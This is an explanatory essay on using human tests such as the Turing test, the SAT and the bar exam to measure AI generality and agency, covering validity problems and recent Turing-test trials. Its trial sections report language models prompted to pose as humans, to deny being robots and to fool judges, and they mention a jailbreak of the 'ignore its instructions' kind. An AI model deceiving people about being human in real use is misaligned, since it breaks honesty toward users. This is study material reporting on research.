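# Using human tests such as the Turing test, the SAT and the bar exam to measure generality and agency in AI

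## What a human test measures and what it is asked to show about an AI

A human test is one designed for people, or one that uses people as its judges or as the standard of comparison, such as the Turing test, the SAT or the American bar exam. AI researchers and companies now routinely give such tests to large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text and that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. People often draw conclusions that go well beyond the results. A model that passes a law exam has answered a set of law questions well, but someone who reads a headline about the result may conclude that the model is intelligent, that it could cope with almost any subject, or that it could do a lawyer's job unsupervised.

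Most conclusions of this kind involve two broad traits, generality and agency. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do, not how well it does any one of them. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps, choosing its own means and acting on its surroundings with little direction. Of the three tests, only the Turing test began even partly as a measure of either trait in a machine, and people still disagree about what it was for.

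### The three tests

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a version in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then has to decide which is the person. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell. The test has no set material to study and no answer key. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* that Turing meant the test as a way to think about what machine intelligence might look like, and that later readers took it too literally as a well-defined test.

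The SAT is an admission exam for American colleges, run by College Board. It lasts 2 hours and 14 minutes and has two sections, Reading and Writing followed by Math, each split into two timed modules. The first module in each section mixes easy, medium and hard questions, and the software then picks a harder or easier second module based on how the student did. According to College Board's *How Scores Are Calculated*, two students with the same number of correct answers can get different scores, because the scoring method (item response theory) also accounts for each question's difficulty and whether the pattern of answers looks like guessing. Each section is scored from 200 to 800. College Board describes the exam as a measure of the reading, writing and mathematics that students learn in high school and that matter most for college and career readiness.

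A bar exam is a licensing exam for lawyers. The most widely used American version in recent years has been the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which 41 jurisdictions used in 2025. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, half of the score comes from multiple-choice questions, 30% from essays and 20% from practical tasks. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours, write six 30-minute essays and complete two 90-minute practical tasks. The practical tasks are the closest to legal work. According to *Preparing for the MPT*, by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which develops the exam, the candidate receives a file of documents with the facts of a case, a library of legal materials, and a memo from a supervising attorney that sets the assignment. The UBE is scored out of 400, and each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark, which was between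 260 and 270 in 2025.

Passing the UBE does not by itself make someone a lawyer. UDC Law's *Getting Started* tells its students that most jurisdictions also require a separate exam in professional responsibility and an investigation of character and fitness. The NextGen UBE is replacing the UBE. Ten jurisdictions gave the new exam in July 2026, and the old one ends in February 2028. The Bar Examiner (2026) describes the purpose of both as supporting decisions about minimum competence for entry-level practice.

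### Why researchers use them

Researchers give human tests to AI systems mostly because the tests already exist. Experts have written and checked the questions, many people have taken the tests, and most people have some idea of what it takes to get into college or pass the bar. Building a new test with a comparable human sample is slow and expensive.

There was also a more principled argument for using human exams. AI researchers have traditionally compared models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and many of these tested only one skill, such as grammar. Ma and Mandal, of Stanford's CodeX, describe how such benchmarks stopped working well once language models could draw on several skills at once, and how academic and professional exams then looked like a remedy. The practice is now common. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had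 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 38.2% took questions from human exams or other existing sources.

These are decent reasons for starting with human tests, but most of them concern convenience. The exception, that experts wrote the questions, is evidence of quality only for testing people. The public's familiarity with the exams helps, but it can also mislead. When a person passes the bar, we assume they have other things that people who pass it usually have, such as years of study, an ability to talk to clients and some common sense, though the exam measured little of this. Ma and Mandal, writing about human candidates, remark that many lawyers would call the exam a far cry from an assessment of their ability to do quality legal work.

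### Generality without agency, and the reverse

A machine can have generality without much agency, or agency without much generality. People have a good deal of both, which makes the two traits easy to confuse. ChatGPT-3.5, used on its own without tools, would answer questions about contract law, organic chemistry or sourdough, but it stopped after each answer and pursued no project while waiting for the next message. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, selected move after move towards a win over a whole game with nobody directing it, but it could do nothing except play Go.

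Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use both systems as examples in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, but they treat generality as one of four dimensions of agency, along with autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its environment) and goal complexity. AlphaGo's narrowness therefore counts against its agency. This suits their focus on governance, because an agent that can act in many domains raises more problems than one confined to a board game. For interpreting tests, it seems better to keep generality out of the definition of agency, since a set of exam questions may be decent evidence of the range of a system's knowledge and nearly worthless as evidence of whether it can carry out a plan. Neither their account nor the definition above requires an agent to have human-like mental states. For example, a robot can find its way across a room and do complicated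 things there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

The distinction matters for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires both range and independence. An exam mostly tests range, and only part of it. The SAT covers two school subjects, and the UBE covers one profession. Even in the bar exam's practical tasks, someone else sets the goal and the deadline and gathers the documents. A judge in a Turing test can raise any subject, so the range is wider, but the machine still only has to hold a conversation.

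François Chollet, an AI researcher, would object to measuring generality by counting the subjects a system already knows. *Beyond Turing* reports his view that intelligence is the ability to efficiently learn skills that training did not prepare the system for, and that generality is the range of skills it can learn. A model that already knows fifty school subjects might be no better than a narrow one at learning a fifty-first. The definition of generality above ("can do or learn to do") covers both existing skills and the ability to learn new ones, but an ordinary exam gives much more evidence about existing skills.

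### From a handful of questions to a prediction

Drawing a broad conclusion from a test takes several steps. The test-taker answers a sample of questions and gets a score. Someone compares the score with other people's, infers from the comparison how much of some trait the test-taker has, and uses that estimate to predict performance in situations the test did not contain. Psychologists call the trait a construct, meaning something a test is intended to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability.

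Suppose a student scores 700 on the SAT's Math section, and a language model answers the same questions and also scores 700.

An exam's questions are a sample of everything it could have contained. We assume that a student is seeing them for the first time and that, if she can solve them, she could solve others like them. Exam security and ordinary experience of students make both assumptions fairly safe. For a model, someone has to check whether the questions or close copies of them were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Someone also has to check that the sample covers what is hard for a model, which may differ from what is hard for a person. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good result would not predict how a language model copes with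 large numbers, where such models have struggled. Exam writers also have little reason to put the same question in five different wordings, but this would be useful for testing models because they can be sensitive to small changes of wording.

College Board treats the student's 700 as an estimate and reports a range in which she would probably score if she took another version of the test. The estimate relies on a statistical model, based on data from people, of how difficult each question is, how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones, and how students guess. If a language model missed easy questions and got hard ones right, the scoring method might well treat the pattern as guesswork, when in fact the order of difficulty was different for the language model. The formula would have been applied correctly, but whoever reports the 700 would still have to show that it summarises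 the language model's answers as well as it summarises a student's.

Comparing a model with people requires stronger assumptions than finding out which of two models gets more SAT questions right. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and tracking progress, but they object strongly to treating a model's results on human tests as measurements of human traits.

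A percentile ranks a score against the scores of a particular group, called the norm group. According to College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*, a Math score of 700 is at the 95th percentile of all American students in the last two years of high school, whether or not they would normally take the SAT, and at the 91st percentile of those who actually took it. Both figures are equally correct. Other choices of norm group can change a percentile much more. On the 2025 distributions for the UBE, a candidate with 270 points scored higher than over 60% of the people who took the exam in February but only about 30% of those who took it in July. One likely reason is that more of the February examinees had failed before. According to The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026), repeaters made up 61% of February examinees across all US bar exams, compared with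 19% in July.

The student's rank is informative about her because she resembles the others in her norm group. She is about the same age, took similar courses and had the same time limit. The language model does not belong to that group. Even if it did at least as well as 91% of test-takers, someone still has to show that this result means the same for the model as it does for a student. Sühr and colleagues point out that the limits apply among humans too: nobody would use the SAT to assess young children, because its makers built it for older adolescents.

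Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the trait that the test is said to measure. It needs an argument because, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes, tests of this kind measure something abstract, indirectly and with no agreed unit, unlike rulers and scales. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists evidence that helps: the questions should cover the whole ability and not just the part that is easy to test, and the scores should correlate with other measures of the same ability and not with measures of unrelated things. For the student, exam boards have gathered evidence like this on many people who resemble her, and it is hard to see how she could get 700 without understanding a fair amount of algebra. For the model, most of this evidence has yet to be collected. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark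 measured what it was said to measure.

Jeremy Roschelle, who studies how people learn, illustrates the difficulty in Communications of the ACM with a housepainter he met on a flight, who had taught himself physics from encyclopedias. The man talked about it fluently and widely but failed whenever he had to trace an answer back to first principles. Exam makers try out their questions on samples of students and keep the ones that separate people of higher ability from people of lower ability, which gives them some empirical protection against being fooled by human test-takers. They never ran that check on machines. Roschelle says ChatGPT is rather like the housepainter. That comparison may well be out of date now that models have improved, but the check on machines is missing either way. Sühr and colleagues describe it more formally as a test of measurement invariance, which holds if people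 and models with the same level of the trait produce the same distribution of answers.

The last step is prediction, which is why colleges and licensing boards use tests. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance outside the test. College Board's *SAT Weekend Understanding Scores* (2025) sets a Math benchmark of 530, which corresponds to a 75% chance of earning a C or better in related first-semester college courses. The student with 700 is far above it. College Board plans to re-examine this benchmark as students who took the newer digital SAT go through college, even though the exam measures the same content.

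Nobody can look up the equivalent for a language model that scores 700. The model won't take first-semester calculus, and its users want to know about other tasks, such as whether it can find the error in a company's accounts. To predict that from the score, someone has to test models with known scores on that kind of work. At least one group has tried something similar in medicine. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Alaa and colleagues in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well models performed on real clinical records.

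## How the Turing test is run and how AI systems have scored

Turing first described his test as a game for three people, then replaced one of them with a computer. Later researchers have changed the number of players, the time limit and the definition of a pass. In 2026 two groups published opposite results, which can only be understood by knowing which version each group ran.

### Turing's procedure

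Turing's 1950 game has three players, A, B and C. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from his text roughly as follows.

1. A is a man and B is a woman. C, the judge (Turing's word was "interrogator"), can be of either sex.
2. C sits in a separate room, communicates with the other two only in writing, and knows them only as X and Y.
3. C questions both. A tries to make C identify them wrongly, while B tries to help C get it right.
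4. C ends the game by declaring which of X and Y is the man and which is the woman.
5. A machine takes A's place, a human plays B, and C now has to say which is which.
6. The experimenter compares how often judges go wrong in the two kinds of game.

The game in which a man imitates a woman sets the standard for the machine. Turing wanted to know whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine in the role of A as with a man. On this interpretation, which Temtsin and colleagues take from the philosopher Jack Copeland, the test has no fixed pass mark. A machine has to fool the judge about as often as men do, so if men succeed in only 10% of games, 10% is enough. The man and the machine both have to pretend to be something they are not, which makes this comparison fairer than one between a machine and a human who only has to be honest.

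Turing also predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People have often mistaken this prediction for the pass mark. A judge who cannot tell the players apart is right 50% of the time, so a judge who is right 70% of the time can still tell them apart fairly often. In 1952 Turing said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass. Unless he had become much more pessimistic in those two years, he probably did not consider the 70% figure, which he expected to see around 2000, a pass.

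The five minutes come from the same sentence. Temtsin and colleagues hold that Turing never set a time limit for the game itself, but Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, treat five minutes as the length he suggested and note that it has become the convention. They also point out that he left much unspecified, including whether the judges should be experts and whether anyone should have an incentive to do well.

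### One witness or two

In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing described a simpler version in which a jury questions a single contestant, either a computer or a person. Most public versions are based on this one. In a two-party test, the judge chats with one unseen partner, called a witness, and decides whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge chats with two witnesses at the same time, knowing that exactly one is human, and decides which one.

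Jones and Bergen argue that the three-party version is harder for a machine. In the two-party version, the judge can only compare the witness's answers with their own idea of how people chat, which may be too generous. A three-party judge can compare a machine's stilted answer directly with a person's natural one. The three-party judge also knows that half of the witnesses are machines, while a two-party judge may start calling every witness human.

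Scores from two-party and three-party games also mean different things. In a two-party study that Jones and Bergen cite, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person in 54% of games and its GPT-4o in 77%. To tell whether these are passes, we would also need to know how often the same judges correctly identified real people. If that was, say, 80%, GPT-4 was still fairly easy to tell apart from a person. In a three-party game, judges compare the model with a person every time. They caught older language models in more than 90% of these games.

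The three-party format may make the test easier for the machine in one respect. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the judge in a five-minute game has to divide the time between two conversations. A witness that sends fewer messages has less opportunity to impress the judge but also fewer chances to make a mistake.

In the largest trial, which used the two-party format, about 1.5 million people played *Human or Not?*, an online game in which both partners had two minutes to guess whether the other was a person or a chatbot. Players identified the chatbots correctly 60% of the time. Because both sides were guessing, some people pretended to be chatbots to mislead their partners, which nobody has a reason to do in Turing's versions.

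### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019. Each year the organisers gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot entered, regardless of its quality. They also offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that could fool half of the judges in a three-party game. Metaculus later used the same standard in a forecasting question. The organisers offered a gold medal and $100,000 for a version that required a robot body. Games lasted from 5 to 25 minutes over the years, and nobody ever won silver or gold.

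In 2014 the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. They used Turing's prediction as the pass mark, so judges had to be wrong only 30% of the time. The chatbot's developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which Temtsin and colleagues think may have made the judges more tolerant of its limitations. Strange grammar and gaps in knowledge are easier to excuse in a boy of that age writing in a foreign language. Temtsin and colleagues see the same tactic in the later two-party study, where the prompt told GPT-4 to be young, sassy and bad at maths.

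### Jones and Bergen's five-minute games

Jones and Bergen released their three-party trial as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in the journal PNAS in May 2026, after adding a set of longer games. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness.

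The screen looked like a messaging app split down the middle. The judge wrote first to each witness, and everyone had to wait for a reply before sending another message. Messages were limited to 300 characters. After five minutes, or sooner if ready, the judge chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages, so a typical judge had only about four exchanges with each witness.

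The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. Software delayed each of their messages based on its length and the length of the previous message, so that the machines did not reply impossibly fast for a human.

Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. It also included things a human player would know, such as the rules of the game, recent news and, for the student games, the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt added an instruction to imitate an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In an earlier exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, this persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 had performed best.

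The results are win rates, meaning the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human.

| Witness | Undergraduate judges | Prolific judges | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
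| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges, even though it had been told that it was in a Turing test and what it had to achieve. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, wrote in The Week that two advanced models had passed, but each had a persona prompt when it did.

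Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules too. With no prompt at all, a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would make the prompt unnecessary. These are good replies if the question is whether someone can make a current system pass. But Jones and Bergen concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves which behaviour would look human. People chose that behaviour after trying several alternatives.

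### Why 50% counts as a pass

In each game, the judge decides which of two players, a person and a machine, is the human. A judge who cannot tell them apart has to guess, so the machine should win about half the time. A win rate well below 50% means that judges can pick out the human.

Careless judges would also produce a win rate of about 50%. If a judge who only wants the course credit clicks at random, the machine will win about half the games, however bad it is. Claiming that a machine passed because its win rate was not significantly different from 50% therefore relies on a null result, meaning a failure to find a difference. There may be no difference, but it could also be that the judges weren't trying or that there were too few games to detect one.

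Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check for judges who weren't trying. If all the judges had clicked at random, ELIZA would have won about half of its games. It won 23%, significantly below chance in both groups. A random click picks ELIZA half the time, so even if every one of its wins came from a random click, judges clicked at random in no more than about 46% of its games. The real share was probably lower, since many of the judges who picked ELIZA gave a reason, for example that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

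ELIZA is a less effective check on small differences, because a judge alert enough to catch a 1960s chatbot can still miss a subtle sign that would give away a better one. The check also doesn't make up for a small number of games. LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games with undergraduates, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. At 36%, judges would correctly identify the human nearly two times out of three.

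GPT-4.5's win rate with the persona prompt was significantly above 50% in both groups, so random clicking cannot explain it.

A machine that judges pick as the human 73% of the time is not indistinguishable from a person. Judges were responding to some real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen conclude that this shouldn't count as a failure, because real people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger, and if two of them played each other, one might well win most of the time. On their account, a judge compares each witness with his own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit the idea of a person better than an actual person does. They add that the human witnesses might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they had also received instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This seems right, and it means that part of the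 73% reflects coaching that only GPT-4.5 received.

### What the judges asked

Most judges made small talk, although they could have raised any subject. Judges asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's own examples about chess and arithmetic did.

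The reasons judges gave most often for their verdicts were writing style (27%), such as a typo or a turn of phrase, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many judges cited only a feeling.

Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard jailbreak, such as telling a chatbot to ignore its instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love. Judges also tended to be right when they identified the human by something the person didn't know, since a modern model has to avoid showing too much knowledge to pass as human.

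Undergraduates were harder to fool than Prolific workers. They asked more questions about logic and maths, but this doesn't explain much of the gap, because they also did better with nearly every other approach. The students and the human witnesses went to the same university, and Jones and Bergen suggest that this common ground helped, because students could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted which judges would be right.

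### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Because four exchanges might be too few for people to identify the models, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 Prolific participants. Each game had to last exactly 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%. They could not reliably tell either language model from a human. GPT-5's lead over its human opponents was only marginally significant.

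This largely answers the objection, though not completely. GPT-4.5 had won 76% of the five-minute games with Prolific judges, so the margin narrowed a lot, but the model and the duration both changed, and either could be the reason. LLaMa-3.1 is a cleaner comparison because the model, the persona and the source of judges stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. With about 140 to 150 games at each length, a drop this size could easily be chance. But a drop is what one would expect if more time helps judges, and within the five-minute trials, judges who talked for longer also did better against LLaMa-3.1. Jones and Bergen say that games of an hour or more might be a harder test.

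### A trial with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues ran their trial at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, and tried to follow Turing's instructions wherever he gave any. As far as they know, nobody had done this before. They ran both kinds of game without a time limit and used the man-imitates-woman game as the benchmark.

Each participant came to the university and played one role in one game. The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each conversation, and the contestants sat in another. Everyone first practised with a dummy chatbot, and judges rehearsed handling two conversations at once. Judges gave their verdict by putting sticky notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the laptops. Turing had said in 1952 that judges should not be experts on machines, so the researchers kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the games with a computer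 contestant. They dropped ten games because of server faults or because participants had misunderstood their roles, which left 37 games of each kind and 185 participants.

The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers chose over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. They prompted it to pose as a student at the university with a gender-neutral name, answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, ask few questions, make frequent grammatical errors, and deny being a robot.

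GPT-4-Turbo failed the test by a wide margin. Judges correctly identified the computer in 36 of 37 games (97%). In the games where a man imitated a woman, they were right in only 16 of 37 (43%), which is not statistically different from guessing.

The computer games averaged 14 minutes, and the man-imitates-woman games averaged 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes and recommend allowing about 44 minutes per game.

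They also review a smaller three-party trial that points the same way. In ten seven-minute games, judges correctly identified ChatGPT-4 in nine. The study reports 0.98% as the probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass, but this is actually the chance that judges who were only guessing would get exactly nine out of ten right.

### Why the results differ

| | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games | Christchurch games |
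|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1 | GPT-5, LLaMa-3.1 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Prompt | Introverted young person, slang | The same | Local student, short formal answers |
| Setting | Online | Online | Two rooms at a university |
| Duration | Up to 5 minutes | Exactly 15 minutes | No limit, 14 minutes on average |
| To pass | Judges do no better than chance | The same | Judges do no better than with a man imitating a woman |
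| Judges correct | 27% (GPT-4.5), 44% (LLaMa-3.1) | 41% (GPT-5), 44% (LLaMa-3.1) | 97% |

The table gives the results with the persona prompt for Jones and Bergen's trials.

We can rule out the pass criterion, because judges who are right 97% of the time have beaten both chance and the Christchurch benchmark of 43% from the man-imitates-woman games. That benchmark is rough, since it comes from 37 games, but it is close enough to 50% to give some support to Jones and Bergen's decision to use chance instead.

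Duration, the explanation that Temtsin and colleagues favour, also looks weak on its own. Their computer games lasted about as long on average as the 15-minute games in which GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed. In their data, judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games, but the computer games produced only one wrong verdict, so they could hardly show an effect of duration. Letting judges continue until they felt sure may still matter.

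The model and the prompt are more likely explanations. The Christchurch study used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and by August 2026 was several generations behind the best models. The prompt may matter even more, since changing it alone raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Formal answers of a sentence or two are close to what many people expect from a chatbot. The Christchurch researchers chose their system after a few screening questions and a short trial conversation, while Jones and Bergen picked the best of several combinations. GPT-4-Turbo may also have replied suspiciously fast, unless the chat program added a pause. The Christchurch prompt included an instruction to wait before answering, but a language model does not control when the software sends its text.

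I doubt, however, that the machine's side explains everything, because GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 3%.

ELIZA won 17% of its games against judges who had 15 minutes, and GPT-4o with the plain prompt won 21%. In the Christchurch test, GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to seem human but did much worse than ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, so either the prompt hurt its performance or the judges were unusually good. The judges had practised, had a quiet room and only one game to think about, and shared a university with the human contestant. Jones and Bergen's undergraduate judges, who had the same kind of common ground, were also harder to fool than their other judges. Jones and Bergen had given their models recent news and course listings, whereas the Christchurch prompt described GPT-4-Turbo as a student there but included no information about the place.

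Temtsin and colleagues think their result may generalise to other language models because progress has become incremental. But the persona prompt also affects results, so one combination of model and prompt is a poor guide to another. Their trial is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo with the formal prompt could not fool attentive judges, but it does not refute the result for GPT-4.5. To find out how much the judges and the setting contributed, researchers would have to test a newer model with the slang-using persona in the Christchurch rooms, or GPT-4-Turbo with the formal prompt online.

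All of these trials used typed conversation. An October 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI*, extends the approach to vision. A narrowing gap is a weaker result than a pass, because some difference between people and machines remains for a judge to find.

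## What passing the Turing test would show

Suppose a machine passed the hardest possible version of the test, with alert judges and no time limit. To conclude that it was intelligent, someone would need an argument roughly like the following.

1. Judges who question the machine searchingly, on any subject they like, cannot tell it from a person.
2. Nothing could hold up under such questioning without being able to do a great many other intelligent things.
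3. Anything that can do all those things is intelligent.
4. So the machine is intelligent.

The argument depends mostly on the second line, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) called the quick-probe assumption in *Can Machines Think?*, a chapter first published in 1985. Nobody has time to test a machine on everything an intelligent being can do, but a conversation can touch on any of it at short notice. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. If the verb is "feared" instead, "they" refers to the committee rather than the group. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a reader has to know something about committees and demonstrators to tell who "they" are.

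Dennett also showed how people can cheat a quick probe. He proposed calling a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor could hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles for lunch. A small town could pass by hiring some musicians, some players and a cook, and renting a painting, so the test works only when nobody is trying to make a town pass it.

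### Definition, guarantee or evidence

The claim that passing the Turing test shows intelligence can be strong or weak. The strongest version is that "intelligent" means able to pass the test. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this definition would make it absurd to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for an irrelevant reason. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), McDermott finds it hard to believe that Turing held this view. Turing designed an early chess program, and he surely thought that a program could act intelligently without being able to talk.

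A weaker claim is that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a machine that fails might still be intelligent. Turing's 1950 paper treats the test this way. A single counterexample, a machine that passes without being intelligent, would refute the claim. If the claim is meant to follow from the concept of intelligence, an imaginary counterexample would be enough.

James Moor made a still weaker claim in 1976, that a pass is good evidence of intelligence, which later discoveries could outweigh. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes this as reasoning to the best explanation, with the machine's intelligence explaining why it passed. Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that a better explanation was that the machine was following a computational procedure. That doesn't seem to be a rival explanation, because a machine might both follow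 a procedure and be intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly holds that if a machine repeatedly survived questioning by judges who knew that one witness was a machine, we would have at least a prima facie reason to think it intelligent.

### Block's lookup table

Block's counterexample is a machine that would pass a one-hour test by looking up every reply. A team of programmers first writes down every conversation that two people could type in an hour with one side always responding sensibly. To keep that side consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. The judge replies, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

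Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The machine can pass an hour-long test but do nothing else, which violates the quick-probe assumption. Block adds that a large enough table could control a robot's whole behaviour, because our senses can distinguish only a finite number of things in a finite time. Such a robot would be a counterexample to the claim that anything able to do everything an intelligent person does is intelligent.

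Nobody could build the table. Block quotes an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 such sentences, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. The observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. McDermott made a more careful count, in which the judge can type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly from a list of 10,000 common words. That allows about 10^367 different messages in a single turn. Over fifty turns it comes to roughly 10^18,350 branches. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, but 367 times 50 is 18,350.)

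Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as passing the test, but it does little against Moor, who can agree that such a machine is imaginable and still treat a pass in the real world as strong evidence. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot made a similar point about Turing in 2009. On their reading, he claimed only that a machine that does well in the game does in fact think, not that this holds in every possible universe.

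### Shieber's reply

Shieber uses the impossibility of the table to argue for the test. He first explains how a sample of conversation can show a general capacity by comparing sampling to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, red probably covers more than half the board. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. Shieber estimates that its chance of handling at least 75% of k conversations chosen at random is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

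Shieber argues that a lookup table could cover only a short conversation, because the size of the table grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Even an enormous increase in storage adds only a few words. On a deliberately generous estimate, the universe can store 10^200 bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, and English carries about one bit of information per character, so a table that filled the universe would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which most people can say in less than a minute. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) puts the limit at about 37 seconds, or 27 seconds if the stored answers have to be close enough to reach the judge in time.

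The same arithmetic shows that a current chatbot is not Block's machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the trials described above, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, enough for a complete table covering about 43 characters of conversation.

Shieber's argument leaves many possibilities between a complete table of conversations and an intelligent mind, and he claims only to have answered Block. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a smaller set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott objects that nobody has found tricks that would make the table much smaller while leaving it obviously unintelligent, and that anyone who seriously tried to find them would be doing AI research.

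McDermott also questions whether the full table would be as stupid as a toaster. Suppose someone had a program that modelled a human mind, and used automatic rules to work out in advance everything it would say in an hour and store the results. The table would be an optimised version of the program, so anyone who thought the program was intelligent would need a reason to deny that the table was too. The case at least shows that an argument is needed for an intuition many people will have, that the intelligence went into making the table and none of it is left when the machine looks up a reply.

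### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle described a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules, which tell him how to match and rearrange the symbols by their shapes, and passes out answers that seem to come from a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

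According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that he would be running a second mind that he has no access to. If someone told him a joke in Chinese, his Chinese answers would show that something had got the joke, but he couldn't explain it in English.

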